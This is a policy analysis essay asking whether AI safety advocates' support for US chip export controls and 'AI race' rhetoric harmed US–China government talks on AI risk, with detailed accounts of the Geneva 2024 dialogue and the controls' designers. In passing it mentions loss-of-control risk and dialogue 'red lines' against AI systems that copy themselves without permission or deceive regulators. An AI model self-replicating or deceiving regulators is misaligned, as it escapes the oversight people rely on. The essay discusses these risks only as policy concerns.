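# Did the Security Framing of AI Safety Damage US–China Talks on AI Risk?

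## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Over the same period the two governments have tried, on and off, to talk about the dangers of AI. They held one round of official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and no more before their presidents agreed in May 2026 to start again.

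People disagree about whether the restrictions spoiled the talks, and about who would be to blame if they did. The dispute centres on AI safety advocates, the people and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Some of them backed the chip controls, and some spoke of China as a rival that must not be first to build the most powerful systems. Critics call it a security framing when advocates present AI safety like this, as a matter of national security and above all of rivalry with China. They think it undercut the cooperation needed to prevent the harm the advocates fear.

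### The charge and the reply

The claim starts from the premise that global AI safeguards cannot work without China, which is home to some of the world's leading AI developers. It holds that advocates had a reasonable idea, to limit dangerous AI by limiting the chips it needs, but around 2021 and 2022 let it become a weapon against China alone. The chip controls and the language of rivalry then created mistrust that blocked any international safety regime. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay, is the fullest statement of this case against the controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes a similar case against the rhetoric, though it traces much of that rhetoric to industry.

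Defenders of export controls answer that the fewer actors can build dangerous systems, the safer everyone is, whether or not Beijing takes offence. Silicon Ranch's blog post *Export Controls Are AI Safety* adds that the institutions working on controls are usually not the ones meeting Chinese counterparts, so both efforts can proceed at once. Other defenders say the controls give Washington leverage, because it can seek concessions by offering to lift them or threatening to impose more. Washington could then strike a "chips for safety" bargain, easing the controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety, though Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes this. The talks may also have stalled for more ordinary reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) points to the make-up of the Geneva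 delegations, while Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames both sides' lack of institutions equipped for such talks.

### What the advocates fear, and why chips matter to them

The fears are of misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person or group uses a powerful AI system to make a biological weapon, for example, or mount a cyberattack. Loss of control means that a system acts against its makers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Americans are not alone in these fears. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that China and the United States both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged possible catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. In November 2026 Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that AI must always remain under human control, according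 to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

Some advocates have a further, opposing worry. They accept the race narrative, the claim that the US and China are racing to build the most powerful AI and that whoever is first gains a lasting advantage. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has taken both sides. According to the Cairo Review essay, in 2017 he warned of a US–China race as a "perfect storm for safety catastrophes"; in 2024 he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips.

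Advanced chips supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. They are an obvious place for a government to intervene because they are physical goods from a handful of firms, whereas algorithms can be emailed across a border. Chip controls also attract people with no interest in AI risk. A China hawk, someone who favours confronting or containing China, can support them for military reasons, and a protectionist for commercial ones. Safety advocates don't all agree about the controls. After Washington eased them, alesziegler, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a message board popular with advocates, wrote that many respected people there thought the change was very bad for humanity, and that their arguments made no sense.

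### What the controls restrict

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls. Its first sweeping rule, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chip-making equipment. The Bureau said in its press release that day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), that the rule was meant to limit China's ability to buy or make high-end chips with military applications. The law firm Thompson Hine reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) that the Bureau was concerned that advanced computing improves data analysis, including through AI, and that China was fast developing supercomputers with military uses.

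Exporters need a licence to ship listed chips to China, and for the best chips the Bureau of Industry and Security has mostly applied a "presumption of denial", refusing a licence unless the applicant can show a reason to grant it. Siddiqui and colleagues date the first semiconductor controls to 2020, under the first Trump administration and before the October 2022 rules, and count four expansions under Joe Biden. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the performance thresholds that decide which chips need a licence. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more chip-making tools, and The Cairo Review associates it with a very large increase in the number of Chinese companies on the US trade blacklist.

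In April 2025 the second Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits, but later dropped the ban after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive (Phenomenal World, 2025). That November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. It made a larger change in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials judge applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case. The chip must score below 21,000 on "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of computing power. An independent laboratory in the US must test it, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number that American customers have received.

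The newest rule tightens export controls again by restricting remote access to chips. Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that such renting could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 570 chips at the performance ceiling set in the January rule. The same measure formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide scheme for rationing chips by country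 that Washington had already declined to enforce.

The controls have therefore changed over time. This helps researchers work out the effects, because they can compare what the two governments did after a tightening with what they did after a loosening.

### Official talks and unofficial dialogues

Official talks, or Track I, are meetings between governments. Each side usually publishes its own summary afterwards, known as a readout, and the two can differ a good deal. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that after the Geneva talks, Washington raised China's misuse of AI and Beijing protested against American "restrictions and pressure". Washington calls the official talks agreed in 2026 the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing calls them the China–US AI dialogue.

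Unofficial (Track II) dialogues bring together scientists, scholars and former officials who do not speak for their governments. The best known on AI risk are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their participants issued a statement in Beijing naming "red lines" for AI, including systems that copy themselves without permission and systems that deceive regulators.

These channels can move in opposite directions. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a contest essay, describes policy cooperation breaking down under the second Trump administration while research cooperation intensified. If that is right, evidence that one channel was harmed does not show that the other was.

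### The order of events

- 7 October 2022: Washington issues the first sweeping chip controls.
- 25 October 2023: the Bureau publishes a tightening, which takes effect on 16 November, according to National Law Review (2023).
- November 2023: Biden and Xi, meeting at Woodside, California, agree to hold talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024: envoys meet in Geneva for what The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) calls the first official bilateral dialogue on AI.
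- November 2024: Biden and Xi agree that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- 2 December 2024: a further tightening takes effect.
- November 2025: Washington suspends the affiliates rule for a year.
- 15 January 2026: the case-by-case policy for H200-class chips takes effect.
- 13–15 May 2026: Trump visits Beijing, and the two sides agree to set up an official AI dialogue.
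- September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington.
- 16 November 2026: the Bureau releases its rule on remote access to chips.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third summit of the year by the count of The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The remote-access rule is due to take effect the same day.

### Three links in the charge

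The charge is a causal claim, and it has three links.

1. Influence: AI safety advocates materially shaped the controls or the rhetoric, so that without them American policy or American talk about China would have been noticeably different.
2. Damage: the controls or the rhetoric left the dialogues fewer, thinner or less frank than they would otherwise have been.
3. Loss: the dialogues, undamaged, would have achieved something that made AI safer.

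The charge holds only if all three links do. Someone who gives each link a 70 per cent probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole charge only about 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the advocates did not influence the controls, the controls may still have hurt the talks, but the responsibility lies with hawks, officials or companies. If the controls did not damage the talks, the advocates may have had a great deal of influence but did no harm by this route. If the dialogues were never going to yield anything, the damage to them was real but mattered little. Even if all three links hold, that would show only that the security framing did some harm, and the controls could still have reduced the danger by more than the lost talks would have.

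Export controls and rhetoric also need to be assessed separately, because either could have damaged the talks without the other. A control is a legal act with a date and a text; it does material harm and gives Beijing a grievance to raise at every meeting. Rhetoric comes from many speakers and does its damage, if at all, by creating mistrust. The two often come from different people. Nvidia, Transformer reports, called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology, using race rhetoric to make the case for selling more chips. Opponents of a Californian AI safety bill used the race narrative to argue against safety regulation, warning in 2024 that the bill would let China take the lead.

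### What would count as evidence

The order of events is the easiest test to apply, though it is better at ruling out causes than at confirming them. The October 2022 controls did not stop Biden and Xi from agreeing to talk thirteen months later, in the same month that the first tightening of those controls took effect. The December 2024 rule cannot explain why there was no second round of talks in the six months before it, unless Beijing saw the rule coming. To judge whether advocates influenced a measure, it is more useful to check whether they proposed it before officials in Washington had settled on it.

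Participants' accounts provide more evidence about motives, but participants have reputations to protect and opponents to blame. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese attendee said the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Transformer reported the remark, citing Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was there. It is modest evidence that rhetoric does damage, but it doesn't show that the security framing of AI safety influenced that rhetoric, since the plan came from an administration that had turned away from the language of safety.

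Cancelling a meeting or giving up a concession deserves more weight than a protest, because a government loses almost nothing by protesting. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the remote-access rule of November 2026, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Xi still met Trump three days later and asked for closer coordination on AI safety. This is evidence to treat with some caution, because a summit also covers trade and Taiwan, and a leader may attend for those reasons.

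Judging damage or loss requires asking what would have happened otherwise, and comparison cases can help with that. The usual comparison is the Cold War, when, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, the US and the Soviet Union cooperated on preventing accidental nuclear detonations despite their rivalry. A closer case is the US–China nuclear statement of November 2024, which AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits to the Geneva talks. If the newsletter is right, the statement strengthens the case for loss, because the talks produced something, but weakens the case for damage, because the chip controls were in force the whole time.

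## How much did AI safety advocates shape US chip controls and talk of an AI race?

Holding AI safety advocates responsible for the chip controls requires identifying who designed the controls and showing that they acted partly out of fear of an AI catastrophe. Reporters and historians agree fairly well on who designed them, but the designers' motives are harder to establish. The talk of an AI race has a separate history and mostly involved different people.

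### The people who designed the October 2022 controls

According to Transformer's summary, WIRED's well-known account, *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, traces the key work on the chip controls to several people, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. They had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

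*Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials and identifies much the same group. It adds Saif Khan, another CSET scholar, and Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress created to study how AI could strengthen American security. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment history, describes the posts that Matheny, Chhabra and McGuire held. The National Security Council (NSC), which appears throughout these accounts, is the president's foreign-policy staff.

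| Person | Before the Biden administration | Part in the controls | Reported link to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of CSET; earlier a researcher on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford | Oversaw technology policy across the NSC and the Office of Science and Technology Policy | His own research |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET scholar | NSC senior director for technology; brought the departments into line | CSET's funding |
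| Ben Buchanan | CSET scholar | White House technology adviser | CSET's funding |
| Saif Khan | CSET scholar | Helped design the controls | CSET's funding |
| Chris McGuire | Research director of the National Security Commission on AI | NSC technology team; looked for weak points in the supply chain and the legal means to use them | None |

These people had proposed such controls before the government adopted them. At CSET, Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Matheny made a similar case to the House Budget Committee in September 2020. According to The Wire China, the group was told during Biden's presidential transition to start work on equipment controls.

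Chivvis writes that by the summer of 2021 the NSC's technology staff had set out their approach in an internal strategy paper, and the cabinet-level committee above them had approved it. The staff had a first plan by late 2021, and Biden approved the controls by early 2022. The staff kept much of the work secret so that Beijing would not learn how extensive the controls would be.

### What the designers were trying to do

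The NSC team's main technical assumption was that AI capabilities grow exponentially with computing power. On that assumption, a small early restriction would have a large effect later, so speed mattered. Many AI safety advocates reason about compute in a similar way, and the team also had informal contact with leading AI laboratories, which Chivvis does not name. Critics are right that the controls drew on ideas from the circles AI safety advocates move in.

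The officials' aims, however, were about China. They told Chivvis's researchers that restricting technology would be essential to winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The Pentagon worried that the Chinese military was catching up. Chhabra summed up the policy as America "pushing back in the tech war" that China had waged for decades. Neither Chivvis nor The Wire China reports fear that an AI system might escape its makers' control as one of the reasons.

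Officials interviewed years later may also exaggerate how much AGI mattered at the time, perhaps by misremembering a worry they acquired in 2023 as one they already had in 2021. Transformer reports that the administration became seriously alarmed about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls.

Public justifications don't always reveal private motives. Samm Sacks told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done, so an advocate who wanted to slow dangerous AI had good reason to argue in terms of military rivalry. The record does not mention loss of control, but this is only moderate evidence that nobody had it in mind.

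Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, also rejected the official rationale, calling the military justification "a nice lie" that people in Washington had told themselves and saying the real aim was economic competition. He had just left an administration that was relaxing the controls, so his remark may partly be a defence of its policy. If he is right, the controls have even less to do with AI safety than their designers' account suggests.

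The group's ties to AI safety are more visible in its funding than in its members' stated motives. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz that gives heavily to reduce global catastrophic risks, funded both CSET and RAND, a research institute that Matheny later ran. It also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. It had given OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. These facts come from Transformer, which discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder. The grants show that people worried about AI catastrophe paid for much of the group's institutional support. They do not show that the foundation chose its grantees' conclusions, and a donor can fund AI research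 without wanting every policy that results from it.

### Pressures that came from elsewhere

Washington began restricting China's access to chips before anyone from CSET took office. The first Trump administration put the telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. The blacklisting hurt Huawei less than expected, so in 2020 the administration turned to the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington restrict goods made abroad with American inputs or know-how. It also blacklisted China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, and pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of the most advanced chip-making machines. McGuire told The Wire China that his colleagues had noticed a chokepoint in the supply chain and that the Trump administration had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools" to use it.

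The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, also recommended export controls on China in its 2021 report to Congress. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, ranked the commission and CSET as the two most influential institutions outside government on this question. Matheny worked at both, so the commission was not a wholly separate cause, but its mandate was national security and its chairman came from the technology industry.

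Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, then went further than the commission, which had called for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. In a speech on 16 September 2022, Sullivan said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The reason was that China could match the computing power of newer chips by linking enough older ones together. Sullivan's technology staff understood this best among the people around him, so his doctrine reflects their influence as well as his own view of China.

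Biden wanted the controls kept narrow and urged his team to "use a scalpel". Four people told The Wire China that he instructed the team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more broadly. The government was still divided over how far to go. Treasury officials thought China would catch up anyway and that America would have more influence if Chinese industry kept depending on American technology. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, shared much of this view. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Energy backed the NSC, giving its technology staff powerful support that had nothing to do with AI safety. Biden sided with the NSC, though the argument slowed the decision and made the first rules more cautious.

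Events over Taiwan determined when the US imposed the chip controls. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island in August 2022 set off large Chinese military exercises, which one official told Chivvis had "enabled us to pull the trigger". Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100, then its most powerful chip, which was close to full production.

Congress mattered more for what followed. Republicans welcomed the 2022 controls and asked for more, and in 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee under Michael McCaul accused the Bureau of Industry and Security of putting commercial interests before national security. By January 2025, according to Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025), the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi and the Republican John Moolenaar were jointly urging the Commerce Department to complete its global chip-rationing scheme. Krishnamoorthi cited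 China's military modernisation and its persecution of the Uyghurs. Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, also from opposite parties, warned against "draconian restrictions" that would help Chinese competitors. Neither pair was arguing about AI catastrophe in the remarks Semafor quotes.

When the controls were revised in 2023, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, which Nvidia had built to stay just inside the 2022 limits. Three other agencies and the White House rejected the idea. By then the preference for strict limits had spread well beyond the few former think-tank colleagues who originally designed the controls, and it would probably have survived their departure.

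### The race narrative before 2024

American talk of an AI race with China took off in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, the New Yorker reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. The New Yorker also reported that one official concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

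Defence contractors made the same argument to win work. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than America on AI. His firm won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Schmidt's commission had already given the argument official standing in its 2021 report. All of this happened before the two essays that critics of AI safety advocates most often cite.

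### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI, and wrote that AI could decide the balance of power and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations to keep America ahead. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. It now manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

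Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October 2024. Most of it is about what AI could do for health and prosperity, but Amodei also proposes that a coalition of democracies keep the best chips from its rivals. He called this an "entente" strategy and credited it to a draft from RAND. In Transformer's summary, authoritarian states could gain a share of AI's economic benefits by adopting liberal democracy, or else face an alliance with superior, AI-equipped armed forces. Amodei has since called for tighter export controls, warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first.

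Both essays appeared after the Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024, so they cannot have affected that meeting or the chip rules of 2022 and 2023. They could still have influenced the decision on whether to hold a second round of talks, the tightening of chip controls in December 2024, the worldwide chip rationing scheme of January 2025, and the attitude of the incoming Trump administration.

The evidence that AI safety advocates shaped the chip controls or the talk of a race is thin. In January 2025 Axios reported on background conversations with Biden's senior officials, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces. The officials talked about ethics, misinformation and job losses, but privately every move was meant to keep China from beating the US on AI. The NSC staff had held that view since 2021. Amodei also took his strategy from RAND, which by then was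 run by Matheny, one of the architects of the controls. It seems more likely that the advocates' essays gave a wide audience an argument that insiders had already accepted.

The connection is even weaker under Trump. Several of his officials doubted that AGI was close, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that America would win if the world ran on American technology, which is an argument for exporting more chips. The Trump administration therefore kept talking about a race while rejecting the main premise of both essays.

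### Companies that used the race against safety rules

People who worry about AI risk have written much of the research on where the race narrative came from. *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 preprint by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how technology companies used the idea of a race to promote a broad agenda that included export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu drew on the preprint for the Transformer article. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors built and promoted the narrative almost entirely by themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a similar argument, that the only real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

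Their case rests partly on Chinese policy. China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a state programme to build AGI would require. Some heads of Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI, though with much less money. So a weaker version of the race claim still holds, in which Chinese firms compete with American ones while Beijing cares more about putting AI to use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel forced to if the race narrative takes hold.

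Companies have invoked the AI race most openly to oppose safety regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website that campaigned against California's AI safety bill in 2024. Meta funded the American Edge Project, which told Americans in 2025 advertisements that they had to protect their lead over China. OpenAI named China more than 30 times in its submission to the Trump administration that year and cited it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

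Other researchers have found the same pattern. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, quotes lobbyists who argued that Congress should block state regulation of AI for ten years because differing state rules would slow America down against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race framing led politicians to sacrifice domestic regulation. It quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Senators Cruz and Cantwell both spoke of beating China, while Altman asked for regulation that "does not slow us down". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage.

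This outside support matters because the preprint and the article are not independent of each other. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is one of the foundations under discussion. But the magazine names that funder as one of the influences on Biden's policy, and the companies' behaviour is on the public record, so it seems less likely that the magazine exaggerated the companies' part to protect its funder.

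According to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), arguments for slowing AI down and arguments for winning a race lead to directly conflicting policies. Slowing down requires restraint and collective action among nations, while winning a race means developing AI faster and holding China back. If so, race talk mostly worked against what AI safety advocates wanted. The exceptions are people such as Amodei, who warn of catastrophe and also want democracies to be first. Amodei is also hard to classify because he founded Anthropic with colleagues who were alarmed by OpenAI's pace, yet Anthropic, which he runs, benefits when its Chinese rivals are short of chips.

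### Disagreement among the advocates

People who study AI risk were warning against race talk well before the controls. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) examined the danger that such rhetoric would encourage developers to cut corners on safety and would increase the risk of conflict. ÓhÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the 2026 preprint.

CSET is hard to place on either side. Some advocates who remember its early years say it tried to calm Washington. Its researchers published work showing that Chinese AI was less advanced than many officials believed, in part because they thought exaggerated fears made an arms race more likely. Helen Toner, one of its senior figures, often wrote against hawkish readings of China. Some of the same people still supported export controls, which they could see as a way to hold China back without speeding America towards AGI. Other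 advocates reply that a policy meant to keep America ahead of China is hawkish by any ordinary definition.

Advocates also disagree about how common the hawkish view was among them. One recollection is that beating China was the mainstream position in their circles just before ChatGPT came out, when the administration was finishing its controls. Another is that people mostly adopted it after moving to Washington, because it is damaging there to say that AI will be immensely powerful and that America need not hurry to beat China. These are personal impressions, and some of the people who offered them said they were unsure. The question still matters, because if advocates became hawkish in Washington, they were following the policy more than leading it.

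The dispute over whether controls count as a safety measure is more recent. Zilan Qian argued in *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"* that Americans who treat export controls as AI safety hinder safety work in China and elsewhere. She had met researchers who assumed that a Chinese colleague would help with work on export controls. In reply, Silicon Ranch defends the label by comparing controls to nuclear non-proliferation, which it says makes the world safer even though it favours the states that already have the weapons. It concedes that this argument does not address who gets to keep the chips, and people who agree that fewer actors should control powerful AI disagree about which ones.

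The post also concedes that limiting China's ability to build the leading models of the time hampered engagement unnecessarily, because those models seemed well below the level at which they would be dangerous. It suggests banning chip sales but giving Chinese companies broad access to computing power through the cloud, with monitoring for dangerous uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule instead restricts that access. On this point at least, someone who defended controls on safety grounds wanted a different policy from the one Washington adopted.

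### How much of the influence claim stands

Much of the case that safety advocates influenced the chip controls holds up. A small network from CSET and the commission had proposed the controls beforehand, held the relevant posts and prevailed over Treasury and Commerce. Washington would very probably have restricted chips without that network, since the Trump administration had already started and the Pentagon, Sullivan and later Congress all wanted to go further. But the rules might well have come later or followed Treasury's preference for keeping China dependent on American technology. The network's clearest contribution seems to be the rules' focus on computing power for AI in general rather than on particular military buyers.

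How much of this to attribute to AI safety advocates depends on who in the network counts as one. Only Matheny has a record of research on existential risk, and the others are connected to AI safety mainly through CSET's funding. The defensible claim is that advocates' money, and at least one advocate in a senior post, made the controls broader or earlier than they would otherwise have been. Officials adopted the controls chiefly to keep ahead of China. If the internal strategy paper of 2021 ever becomes public, it could show whether loss of control played any part in their reasoning.

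The claim holds up much less well for talk of an AI race than for chip controls. Companies and defence contractors were promoting the race narrative years before Aschenbrenner and Amodei published their 2024 essays, and they went on using it to defeat safety rules that many advocates supported. The essays made the narrative more respectable among people who worry about AI, and the two men's support may have carried extra weight because such people might have been expected to resist it. Nobody has measured that effect, and it came too late to influence the Geneva meeting.

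## What happened at the Geneva talks in May 2024, and why was there no second round?

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, one of the designers of the chip controls, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese delegation. Three months later the two governments agreed to hold a second round, but they never did, and official talks on AI lapsed until 2026.

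### How the two sides agreed to meet

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI, but the experts did not meet until six months later. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, settled on a first formal round when they met in Beijing in April 2024, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024). The presidents had also agreed to restore military contacts, which resumed sooner. The two countries' top generals spoke by telephone in December and lower-ranking officials met in January, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024).

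American officials described their terms to reporters on the Friday before the meeting. One, quoted in Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), wanted to exchange views on technical risks, with an emphasis on advanced systems. The officials ruled out a joint statement and any technical collaboration. They also said that America's "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). Those policies plainly included the chip controls. One official complained that China's rapid use of AI in civilian and military fields often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. Another said the two countries were competing to shape the rules for AI, though Washington hoped that every country could accept some of them.

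Beijing still sent a delegation. If the controls had made talks worthless to China's leaders, they could have publicly cited the briefing as a reason to stay away. But attending had little downside for them. *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, a Project Syndicate essay from later that year, argues that both governments wanted the rest of the world to see them talking, whatever they expected from the talks.

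On 8 May, six days before the meeting, House members from both parties unveiled a bill to extend export controls from chips to AI systems themselves. According to *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, the bill would let the Commerce Department restrict exports of AI software and model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained system. It would also let the department stop Americans from working with foreigners on AI systems it considered a risk to national security.

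The bill was only a proposal from legislators who had no part in the talks. But the Biden administration was reportedly planning its own safeguards to keep China from getting the most advanced American models, so Beijing had reason to expect more restrictions. Xu and Yang quoted Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University, who welcomed the Geneva meeting as a significant step and said that American containment had made dialogue on AI more difficult. His remark shows that a Chinese specialist connected the restrictions with the talks at the time, but he was speaking to a state newspaper and did not say what the delegates could otherwise have discussed.

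### What each government reported

The delegates met behind closed doors, and each government published its own readout the next day. The White House released the *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Yang's department posted the Chinese readout on WeChat, and the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) reprinted it in Chinese and English.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
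|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Topics | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | Technology risks, global governance, and other concerns of the two sides |
| Principles | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, so that rich and poor countries can benefit | AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and should put people first |
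| Who should set the rules | Governments should keep building a global consensus | The United Nations should take the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | A "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure |
| Next steps | Keep lines of communication open, as part of managing competition | Carry out what the presidents agreed at Woodside |

The principles are close enough that either delegation could have signed the other's. Washington did not mention Beijing's complaint about US restrictions, and Beijing did not mention Washington's complaint about misuse. Keaten and Chan pointed out that the White House never explained which misuse it meant. *A few thoughts*, a Geopolitechs commentary on the meeting, suggests that it may have meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and that American officials were partly addressing voters at home.

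The Chinese complaint was also general. "Restrictions" could refer to the chip controls, the new House bill, or Biden's 2023 order limiting American investment in Chinese AI. In English versions of the readout, the delegates discussed issues of "mutual concern", but the Chinese phrase is closer to "the concerns of each side", which suggests two separate agendas. The complaint was one sentence near the end of a paragraph about Beijing's views on governance. The readout doesn't show how long the delegates spent on each subject, so the controls may have dominated the day or come up once as a matter of routine.

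Neither government promised another meeting, though the Chinese headline called the event the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue, which implies a series. Nathaniel Fick, then the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, said in June that Washington wanted to continue the talks. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports his remarks and adds that the two governments could discuss how they align leading systems with human values. That would have been a conversation about AI safety as its advocates use the term.

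### Officials who wanted different conversations

Scott Singer, a Carnegie Endowment researcher who convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts, offers the best-known explanation for Geneva's meagre results. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. He adds that any exchange of chips for safety "was rejected in 2024", which fits what American officials told reporters before the meeting.

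China-US Focus gives a similar account of China's aims. Its article, published a month after the talks, reports that Chinese delegates tried to reverse the tightening of American technology limits and proposed joint AI research projects instead. American officials had ruled out both before they left Washington. The article gives no source for this, but it was written long before the talks lapsed, when no one yet needed to explain why they had.

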